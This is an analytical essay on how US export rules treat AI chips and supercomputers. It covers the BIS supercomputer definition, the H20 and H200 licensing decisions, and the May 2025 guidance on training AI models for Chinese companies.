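A note to the definition illustrates the volume limit with 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet high. The example allows 16 square feet for each rack, which gives 400 racks. The volume can include empty space between racks, and a machine can extend over adjacent floors.

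This limit could exclude a powerful supercomputer built with older, less dense hardware. Tianhe-2 occupied about 7,750 square feet. At the same density, a 100-petaflop machine would have needed about 14,000 square feet, more than twice the limit, so it would not have met the definition.

H100s take up far less room. At four servers per rack, 187 servers need 47 racks and about 750 square feet, or 12 percent of the permitted floor. The full 400 racks would hold 12,800 H100s with a combined speed of about 858 petaflops. Nvidia's later GB200 system has 72 chips per rack, and about 35 of those racks reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision.

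An operator could still stay outside the definition by putting no more than 186 H100 servers in any space of 41,600 cubic feet, which would leave more than half of the 400 rack positions empty. This would waste floor space and require longer cables, so few operators would do it except to avoid the clause. Whether a modern AI cluster of normal density meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on its speed rather than the volume limit.

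### Objections from industry

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the October 2022 rule and answered many of them in October 2023. One commenter complained that the supercomputer threshold was not difficult to reach, so the clause could prohibit shipping even a standard laptop if somebody "used" it in such a machine. BIS replied that the definition had clear technical parameters and that it had explained its security concerns, but it did not address the laptop example.

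Another commenter wanted BIS to stop applying its foreign direct product rules to the least sensitive goods, warning that the rules would lead foreign manufacturers to design American technology out of their products. BIS refused because many of these goods can be useful whatever their level of technology. Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, supports BIS's reasoning. But that reasoning does not address the commenter's commercial concern, which BIS said elsewhere it was monitoring.

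To apply the rules, foreign manufacturers also had to know whether a part would end up in a supercomputer in China, perhaps after several other companies had handled it. One commenter predicted that many would break the rules through ignorance or misunderstanding. BIS agreed that the burden on these manufacturers had increased and offered a model certificate that companies in a supply chain could use to tell each other that the EAR might apply. A certificate can only pass on what a company knows, so it is of little help if nobody in the chain has asked the final customer.

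A commenter also questioned whether the controls would work, arguing that China's military systems mostly used older chips made in China, and that China could probably develop better ones, though slowly and at considerable cost. BIS accepted that some weapons did not need the most advanced chips, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons did.

### Four difficult clusters

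Three sellers might each supply servers with ordinary processors to the same hall in Shenzhen, with each order adding 40 petaflops at 64-bit precision. The orders together make a 120-petaflop supercomputer, although none of them comes near the threshold alone. A seller who knows the whole plan needs a licence even for the first delivery, because the clause covers the development and production of a supercomputer as well as its operation. A seller needs no licence if it knows only about its own 40 petaflops and has seen no warning signs.

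Only the buyer is sure to know the total computing power. If it bought the servers for web hosting and later joins them into a supercomputer, that change of end use can itself need a licence. BIS would struggle to enforce this against a company in Shenzhen with no American business. One commenter warned that an operator could sign an honest end-use statement, then quietly upgrade a computer past the threshold with other companies' equipment. The commenter asked for a published list of known supercomputers. BIS said it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List, but this helps sellers only after officials have found the machine.

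Two neighbouring halls with 60 petaflops each could count as one supercomputer, depending partly on how they are wired. BIS said that a typical supercomputer has thousands of processing cores working in parallel in the same place, joined by a fast connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and that computers linked over long distances through the internet do not qualify. If a fast cable joins the halls and the racks in each cover 3,000 square feet, the halls probably form a single system of 120 petaflops within the volume limit. If the racks in each hall are instead spread evenly over 5,000 square feet, any block of 6,400 square feet contains only about 77 petaflops, and the pair probably falls outside the definition. A seller would need both the floor plan and the network plan to work this out, and the operator could add the cable later.

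The clause applies to an online shop in Hangzhou that wants a cluster to train a chatbot if the servers could reach 110 petaflops at 64-bit precision. This holds even if the shop will only ever use 16-bit arithmetic, because the definition depends on what the hardware could do. A weapons laboratory with a 20-petaflop machine is outside this clause, though the nuclear end-use rule or the Entity List may well cover it.

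In 2023 BIS asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly count as supercomputers, and how it could limit the clause to machines that support foreign government agencies. The February 2025 text does not include such a limit. The definition can also miss AI hardware, because it does not count 16-bit speed. The smallest H100 cluster that qualifies can reach about 1,480 petaflops at 16 bits, but a cluster of chips that were fast only at 16 bits could match that speed without meeting the definition.

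The last cluster belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen but is in Johor, Malaysia. It has 3,000 H100s and reaches 201 petaflops, twice the threshold. The supercomputer clause does not apply, even if engineers in Shenzhen run every program on the machine, because it is not in or bound for Macau or a D:5 country. If the company later ships the servers to China to build the same machine there, the clause applies to that reexport.

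The seller still needs a licence for the H100s because the company is headquartered in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to section 742.6, which is separate from the supercomputer clause. Shipping the chips to Malaysia now also needs a licence. A commenter had warned BIS that Chinese customers could avoid the supercomputer clause by renting computers abroad. BIS later addressed this loophole in its November 2026 rule on data centres.

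These other requirements all concern advanced AI chips and related products, so they would not apply if the Shenzhen company built its Malaysian supercomputer from ordinary processors. The seller could ship those processors to Johor without a licence, unless another restriction such as the Entity List applied. It would still need a licence to ship them to an identical machine in Shenzhen.

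## The H20 and H200 chips and the supercomputer concern

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its limits on AI chips in October 2023. The chip has a TPP of 2,368, about half the main control's threshold of 4,800, so that control did not require Nvidia to get a licence to sell it in China. Nvidia began taking orders in early 2024 at about $12,000 a chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. But the H20 falls under code 3A991, which is on the supercomputer clause's list. If Nvidia knew that a customer in China would put the chips into a large enough cluster, it needed a licence for every chip.

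Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed but kept its memory fast. The chip can read 4 terabytes a second from its 96 gigabytes of memory. Fast memory helps with inference because a chip running a language model has to keep fetching the model's parameters as it generates an answer. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress in April 2025, cited an industry analysis that found the H20 about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, though much slower at training.

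### How many H20s make a supercomputer

How many H20 chips it takes to meet the EAR definition of a supercomputer depends on which arithmetic counts as "single-precision (32-bit)". An H20 performs 44 teraflops (trillion operations a second) in ordinary single precision and 74 teraflops in TF32, Nvidia's reduced-precision format for AI.

The table also includes the 2,048 H800s on which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China. Its links between chips are slower, and its 64-bit speed is only about 1 teraflop, but its other speeds are the same as the H100's.

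| Arithmetic counted | Threshold | H20s needed | Total for 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary single precision | 200 petaflops | 4,546 | 137 petaflops |
| TF32 | 200 petaflops | 2,703 | about 1,013 petaflops |
| 64-bit | 100 petaflops | 100,000 | about 2 petaflops |

The 64-bit threshold is irrelevant to the H20, because reaching it would take 100,000 chips, which would need nearly eight times the permitted floor space at four servers per rack. H20s can easily reach the 32-bit threshold. The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,703 of them would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. With the same layout, 4,546 would take up about 26,000 cubic feet, still well below the limit of 41,600 cubic feet.

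### The case against Tencent and DeepSeek

The Institute for Progress argued that Tencent had "very likely" breached the clause with a cluster of H20s, and that DeepSeek's training cluster was probably in breach too. It used the TF32 speed in its calculations and also listed the H20's ordinary single-precision speed, but did not explain why it chose TF32.

For DeepSeek, that choice decides the matter. The company's 2,048 H800s exceed the threshold five times over in TF32 and reach only about two-thirds of it in ordinary single precision. The ordinary reading fits the words of the definition better, and on that reading the cluster was not a supercomputer. The conclusion could still change if DeepSeek had more chips in the same place than it reported, since 2,986 H800s would have been enough. (Had DeepSeek used unmodified H100s, 2,048 would have passed the 64-bit threshold, at 137 petaflops.)

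The argument about Tencent is less direct, because nobody outside the company knew how large its cluster was. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. The Institute for Progress assumed that the full training required 3.5 × 10^24 operations. An H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 2,700 of them at full speed would have taken about 101 days. Real training runs are slower. At 40 to 90 percent of full speed, the institute estimated four to nine months and considered the upper end more realistic. DeepSeek had trained a model of about the same size in less than two months, so it seemed likely that Tencent had used more than 2,700 chips.

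With ordinary single precision, Tencent could have used 4,545 H20s without reaching the threshold. The same calculation then gives 67 to 151 days. Those exact figures appear in a footnote by the Institute for Progress, so it may have done the calculation both ways. Five months is slow for a large AI company, but it is far weaker evidence of a breach than nine months.

The stronger evidence was the size of the new orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered H20s worth at least $16 billion, or about 1.33 million chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that the companies would have had to divide these among at least 494 clusters to avoid building a supercomputer. Using ordinary single-precision performance lowers the minimum to 294, but that is still hard to believe because these companies save money by building large data centres. The Institute for Progress concluded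 that the orders were a red flag and that Nvidia had a duty to ask about them.

A company that uses H20s for inference can run thousands of separate copies of a model, each on one or two servers, so it isn't clear that a data centre full of these servers would be a single system. But most large data centres connect their servers with a fast network anyway, so the owner could switch them to a joint training run without rewiring them.

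Even a cluster above the threshold would not prove that Nvidia had broken the rule, because a violation depends on what the company knew when it shipped the chips. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia declined to comment beyond its stock-market filing. Their article repeats the accusations against Tencent and DeepSeek but includes no reply from either company.

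### The notice of April 2025

The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to send Nvidia an is-informed letter, but officials had already contacted the company. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export any H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that this requirement would apply indefinitely. Nvidia announced this the next day and said it expected a charge of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge was $4.5 billion. The Commerce Department said the new requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

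Nvidia told investors that the government was addressing the risk that someone might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. This wording is close to that of section 744.23, whose paragraph on is-informed letters lets BIS act on a risk of "use in, or diversion to" a forbidden use. The Institute for Progress later added a note to its article saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the clause. The note overstates Nvidia's filing, which described a risk but did not say that officials had found any breach.

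Because the notice requires a licence for every H20, an official only has to check the chip's model and destination, and doesn't have to find a supercomputer. To enforce the clause itself, BIS would have had to establish how many H20s a customer had connected within 41,600 cubic feet, and what Nvidia had known about it beforehand. Nvidia knew the size of an order and the name of the buyer, but it could not tell whether Tencent would spread 10,000 chips over five cities or put them all in one hall, and Tencent could change its plans after delivery.

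This simplicity hurt small buyers. Nvidia now needed a licence even to sell a Chinese hospital group ten servers for reading scans. Those servers would contain 80 H20s with a total of 3.5 petaflops, less than 2 percent of the supercomputer threshold.

The notice also seems to go beyond the paragraph it was probably based on. That paragraph concerns a specific export "to a certain end-user", whereas Nvidia described a requirement for the whole of China. Nvidia said the requirement also covered any of its other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The definition of a supercomputer includes neither measure. Officials may have been at least as worried about inference as about supercomputers. The Institute for Progress openly stated both concerns. It recommended the supercomputer clause as a quick way to stop the shipments, and a new rule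 based on memory as the lasting solution.

### The reversal in summer 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China. In August it emerged that the government wanted 15 percent of the revenue. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said officials had expressed this "expectation" but had not published a regulation (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Nvidia warned in a filing that such a payment could expose it to lawsuits.

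Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had long argued that export controls would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and shut American companies out of the market. His argument is a reason to accept the risk of a supercomputer, but it doesn't reduce that risk. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't reduce it either, because it doesn't limit the size of a cluster.

Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter before Gordon's article and left them out of its next forecast, though Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion if political problems eased. Chinese officials were pressing local companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and questioned whether the chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. The US licence requirement also remained. By December the United States had approved H20 exports only on a limited scale, according to the Institute for Progress'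 *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*.

### Conditions on the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much faster chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The offer included AMD's MI325X, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same calculating speed, which gives it 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Nvidia rates the H200 at 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, compared with 1 for the H20, so 1,493 H200s make a supercomputer, the same number as for the H100.

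BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The sales still need licences, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The case-by-case review covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad.

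To qualify, the exporter has to certify a series of facts about the buyer:

| Condition | Who provides the assurance |
|---|---|
| The chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | The exporter confirms it |
| No party to the sale is on the Entity List or subject to certain US sanctions | The exporter confirms it |
| No military user, listed party or sanctioned party will get remote access | The exporter confirms it |
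| The buyer screens customers to prevent forbidden remote access | The buyer describes its procedures and the exporter sends them to BIS |
| BIS knows the intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela | The buyer, or another party that knows, gives the exporter a list for BIS |
| A buyer that rents out the chips, and its cloud customers, obey the bans on military and other forbidden users | The exporter verifies it, through the buyer if necessary |
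| They do not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS | The exporter verifies it, through the buyer if necessary |
| They do not give forbidden users remote access, even indirectly, to algorithms trained on the chips | The exporter verifies it, through the buyer if necessary |
| The buyer's site has physical security | The exporter describes it |

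BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not commit to visiting data centres or reading their usage records. Much of the information comes from the buyer, which has the strongest interest in getting the chips. The licence application also includes the list of cloud customers, but a large cloud provider gains new customers every day.

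The rule is stricter about checking the chips themselves. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in any party to the sale must test a sample and certify that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated. A chip's speed can be tested before export because it will be the same in Shenzhen, whereas there is no equivalent test for a promise about future customers.

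The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. For each product, the TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP shipped to customers in the United States. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sums up the policy as "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement". It estimates that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, and would at first rise by 150,000 a quarter. On the production estimates it cites, China would need one and a half to four years to make that much computing power itself.

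These conditions hardly mention the supercomputer risk anymore. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that the sale must not be prohibited by end-use controls, but the certification on forbidden uses refers to the military, weapons and sanctions provisions and omits the supercomputer clause. The exporter also doesn't have to state how many H200s the buyer will connect.

### What happened to the licensed chips

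By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). More buyers received licences over the following weeks, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries in July as negligible. The Chinese government was holding the chips back to reduce dependence on American technology. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

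In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A company that installed its 10,000 chips together could build a 670-petaflop supercomputer at 64-bit precision.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200. If that money had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H20. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time or the estimate is too high.

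Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR, so the chips stored there had already reached the destination that required an export licence. Reuters' sources said small quantities had gone on to the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If an intermediary sold them to someone other than the licensed buyer, the sale could be an in-country transfer needing its own permission, but US officials could enforce that requirement only if they detected the sale.

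Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) summarises licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. If all 150,000 are H200s, they would be enough for about 100 clusters at the supercomputer threshold. Nineteen months earlier, the Institute for Progress had accused Tencent over a cluster of perhaps a few thousand H20s.

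The committee pointed out that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers only after they got their licences. Being on the list does not in itself prove a breach of the January conditions, because BIS has its own definition of a military end user. It does show that two departments of one government can reach different conclusions about the same company's military ties.

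In a letter of 12 November published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, alleged that the Commerce Department had approved sales to "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If they are right, officials missed a problem that a single visit could have revealed, and the descriptions of those buyers' physical security were unreliable. Wyden and Neal also called the 25 percent fee an unconstitutional tax on exports. Because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, the government collects the fee as a tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

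*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. A rushed review would especially weaken this policy, because the reviewers are the only independent check on what a buyer has promised about its customers.

Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself. Kress, interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, announced on 17 November that the company was no longer sending licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). In early December CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported accusations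 that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies had obstructed investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips. Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, another American product, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export limits. Graphics cards do much of their computing in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a few thousand in one hall could well reach 200 petaflops. If the card falls under one of the supercomputer clause's codes, these orders could raise the same problem as the H20.

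## The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

A Chinese AI developer that cannot import advanced chips can rent them in another country. BIS addressed this practice on 13 May 2025 in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It warned that companies may need a licence to supply chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, if the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning applies to any party headquartered in those places, not to a list of named companies. BIS published separate guidance on spotting diverted chips the same day.

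### Cloud computing opinions from 2009 to 2014

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules covered cloud computing. Its letter described customers who stored data or ran predetermined programs, and a provider that could not see which application a customer was running. BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual could still be an export. The provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

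BIS kept one restriction on the service itself. Under section 744.6, an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A company in Virginia could rent computers to a foreign engineering firm without asking what they were for, but if it learned that the firm was designing missiles in one of those countries, it needed a licence to continue.

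Two more opinions followed. In January 2011 BIS decided that cloud providers do not become exporters merely because they employ foreign IT staff. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the users of cloud services and had considered only a few situations. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who run software on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, since the customer only sends data to the server and receives the results. Even a foreign government could use certain restricted encryption software this way without a licence. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought the third opinion completed BIS's explanation of how providers could legally serve customers abroad.

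Each opinion answered one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Still, the opinions left a large gap once BIS began to control AI chips. Sellers needed a licence to ship H100s to a Shenzhen company's data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian provider, usually without anyone needing a licence.

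### Training in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the parameters of the most powerful AI models. BIS used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of a model's abilities, and set the threshold for parameters at 10^26 operations. For a simple model, the rule estimates the total as

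operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training data. Running the model on one piece of data takes about 2N operations, and working backwards through it to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words), would need 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. The 800 H100s in the Texas manufacturer's order would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of full speed.

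The rule also added a red flag for cloud providers that helped to train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. Whatever the model's purpose, BIS thought there was a substantial risk that the customer would send the trained parameters abroad without a licence, and that the provider would then have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, then apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

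Critics in industry and allied countries argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025). A few days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

The policy statement has no minimum model size, so it could apply to a model the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large or a much smaller one. The Institute for Progress had estimated that training Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

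### The three activities

The first activity in the policy statement is supplying advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a party that will use them to train models for or on behalf of a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS gives foreign cloud providers as an example of such a recipient. The Texas manufacturer would do this if it shipped its 100 servers to Osaka knowing that the Japanese provider would train a model on them for the developer in Beijing.

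The second is an in-country transfer of chips that a cloud provider or another party already has. The Japanese provider might buy the servers for hospital work, then change the end user by selling 20 of them to another company in Osaka that trains models for the Beijing developer.

It is less clear whether renting the servers to the Beijing developer would count. BIS refers to training by "the transferee", but in a rental the servers stay with the provider. Treating the developer as a new end user would be hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, which put the rental of computing capacity outside the EAR. BIS called the policy statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions but did not specify which conclusions had changed.

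The third activity is support by a "U.S. person", a category that includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It covers any contract, service or employment that the person knows will be used for such training or may assist it. An American cloud company that rents out servers in Virginia could be covered even though no chips leave the country. BIS did not limit this part to support involving American chips, so it could also apply to an American engineer who helps a Beijing company train a model on Huawei chips.

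### Knowledge of the customer and of the purpose

For each of the three activities, the exporter, provider or US person must know that the training is for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The sentence that introduces the activities also requires knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

A seller who knows only that the customer is Chinese therefore does not meet the test. The table applies the test to the Texas manufacturer in May 2025, assuming no other restriction covers the sale.

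| What the manufacturer knows about the servers in Osaka | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| They will train a shopping chatbot for a Beijing company | No |
| They will train a model for a Beijing company, which will supply it to Chinese military intelligence | Yes, on BIS's reading of its rules |
| They will train a model for a Korean company, which will supply it to Chinese military intelligence | Probably, by the same reasoning, though the statement does not describe this case |
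| They will run a finished model for Chinese military intelligence | Yes, under section 744.22, though the statement does not describe this case |

As the last two rows show, the licence requirement comes from the military or weapons purpose, not from where the customer is headquartered. BIS singled out training for Chinese companies as a case where such a purpose is more likely.

Summaries of the statement can easily lose the second condition, the weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Crowell & Moring opened a client note by describing controls on training models for companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries, and mentioned the purpose only later, in its detailed explanation. A company that read only the opening could conclude that it had to turn away every Chinese customer.

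Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains how the two conditions work together. A supplier first checks whether anyone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer. If so, that is a red flag, and the supplier has to investigate the model's purpose. The firm thinks ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case. On this view, a supplier of chips for the shopping chatbot doesn't need a licence but should keep some evidence of the model's purpose.

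### Sections 744.22 and 744.6

The military-intelligence restrictions date from January 2021, when BIS issued *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. Section 744.22 covers exports and transfers, and section 744.6 covers the conduct of Americans. Other sections of part 744 deal with exports for nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

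BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military intelligence narrowly, as the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but notes that its list for the restricted countries is not complete. A model that plans fuel deliveries for a Chinese tank brigade would probably fall outside this section. A different section covers ordinary military users in China, but only for specified goods, and BIS did not mention that section in the policy statement.

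The countries also differ. Section 744.22 applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. The D:5 group has more members, including Lebanon and Libya. If a Libyan company trained a model for Libya's military intelligence service, that customer would meet the statement's first condition, but section 744.22 would not require a licence. To require one, BIS would need to find a weapons purpose or use another rule.

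Applying section 744.22 to training takes some interpretation, even for China. BIS defines a military-intelligence end use as developing, producing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on certain military equipment in support of a military-intelligence organisation. A language model that summarises intercepted emails may not count as such equipment. The section also covers items intended "for" a military-intelligence end user, but in this case the Intelligence Bureau would receive a model, while the chips stayed in Osaka. BIS evidently thinks that supplying chips to train a model for the bureau can fall under the section, but it cited the section in a footnote without explaining why.

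Section 744.6 fits more easily, because it covers services. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), bars Americans without a licence from performing any contract, service or employment that they know "may assist or benefit" military intelligence in the restricted countries. This is broader than the wording BIS applied to cloud providers in 2009, which covered only services that would "directly assist" a weapons project. The restriction applies even if the work involves no product subject to the EAR, so an American engineer who knowingly helps train the email model in Beijing needs a licence regardless of who made the chips.

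Few applicants would get a license, because BIS presumes denial for military intelligence under both sections, and under section 744.6 it denies applications for support that would make a material contribution to weapons of mass destruction. In July 2024 BIS proposed broader controls on military and intelligence users in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). As of August 2026, the general prohibitions in section 744.6 still covered military intelligence but not the rest of the armed forces.

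### What a policy statement can change

An agency can use a policy statement to explain how it intends to apply its powers, but not to create a licence requirement that its regulations lack. To penalise the Texas manufacturer, BIS would have to prove a breach of section 744.22 or another regulation, and the manufacturer could argue that the regulation did not cover training. The statement also commits BIS to little, because BIS wrote only that the three activities "may" require a licence and can revise the document at any time.

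BIS could have issued a binding rule immediately instead of guidance, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. It could also have used section 744.6 to notify all Americans that training models for Chinese companies required a licence, as it did in October 2022 for supporting advanced chip production in China. Americans who support that production need a licence whether or not they know of any link to weapons. For model training, BIS left in place the burden of establishing a forbidden purpose.

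Law firms disagreed about whether the statement changed the rules. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* said that BIS "quietly expands" its catch-all controls. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* and Crowell & Moring both described BIS as emphasising the existing catch-alls, though Reed Smith's headline also referred to BIS imposing "other controls". WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) took a middle view, noting that the new documents were not regulations but arguing that they gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger licence requirements.

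The legal text supports the firms that read the guidance as a reminder of existing rules. The restrictions on military intelligence and weapons were already in force, and the policy statement applies them to a new activity, training AI models. Miller & Chevalier and WilmerHale are describing a practical change. Before May 2025, a cloud provider could say it had never considered that a Chinese customer's model might help military intelligence. That excuse is much weaker now that BIS has warned the industry.

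A general warning is still poor evidence about a particular customer. BIS wrote that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" forbidden uses, but its definition of knowledge requires awareness of at least a high probability. A supplier could know that some Chinese models might help an intelligence agency without knowing that a particular hospital chatbot very probably will. BIS would need facts about the customer, such as a military contract or a request to train on intercepted radio signals. A supplier that saw such facts and asked no questions would face far more legal risk than one that had only read the policy statement.

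### The threat of the Entity List

BIS also warned that foreign parties may go on the Entity List, even if they break no rule, if they train models that "could support" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for or on behalf of parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This standard is much easier to meet than knowledge that a model will have such a use, since almost any capable language model could support an intelligence agency.

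The threat of being put on the Entity List matters most to providers that the licence rules barely cover. A Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully in 2023, employs no Americans and rents computing power to a developer in Shenzhen could argue that it exports nothing. If BIS listed the company, suppliers would need a licence to send it new chips and spare parts. Crowell & Moring compares this to a secondary sanction, which penalises foreign companies for dealings that US law does not otherwise forbid them.

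BIS can make this threat without proving what the provider knew about a model's purpose. But the provider cannot tell which customers are safe to accept, because BIS did not explain how likely or how serious the support would have to be. A cautious provider might turn away every Chinese customer, including those the two knowledge conditions were supposed to spare. A provider that can run its business on Chinese chips has less reason to worry about the threat.

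### What counts as training

The policy statement defines training in a footnote as involving "feeding large quantities of data into the model" while optimisation algorithms evaluate the quality of its outputs and improve its performance. BIS took this wording almost unchanged from its introduction to the AI Diffusion Rule, but left out the next sentence, which explained that the algorithms adjust the model's parameters. That adjustment is the clearest difference between training and inference.

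Fine-tuning usually takes much less data than the original training. By the Diffusion Rule's formula, fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^18 operations. One server with eight H100s, running at 40 percent of full speed, could finish in under ten minutes. Ten million tokens would fill dozens of novels, but a large model trained from scratch uses trillions, so a provider could argue that ten million tokens is not a "large quantity" of data.

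That argument is weak. The process is otherwise the same, and the Diffusion Rule explicitly counted fine-tuning as training. It made an allowance for models built on openly released ones if the extra training stayed below 25 percent of the total or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the second figure as 2 × 10^25.) Fine-tuning may also reveal a model's purpose better than the original training. If the data consist of labelled satellite pictures of warships, the provider has an obvious reason to ask who wants the model.

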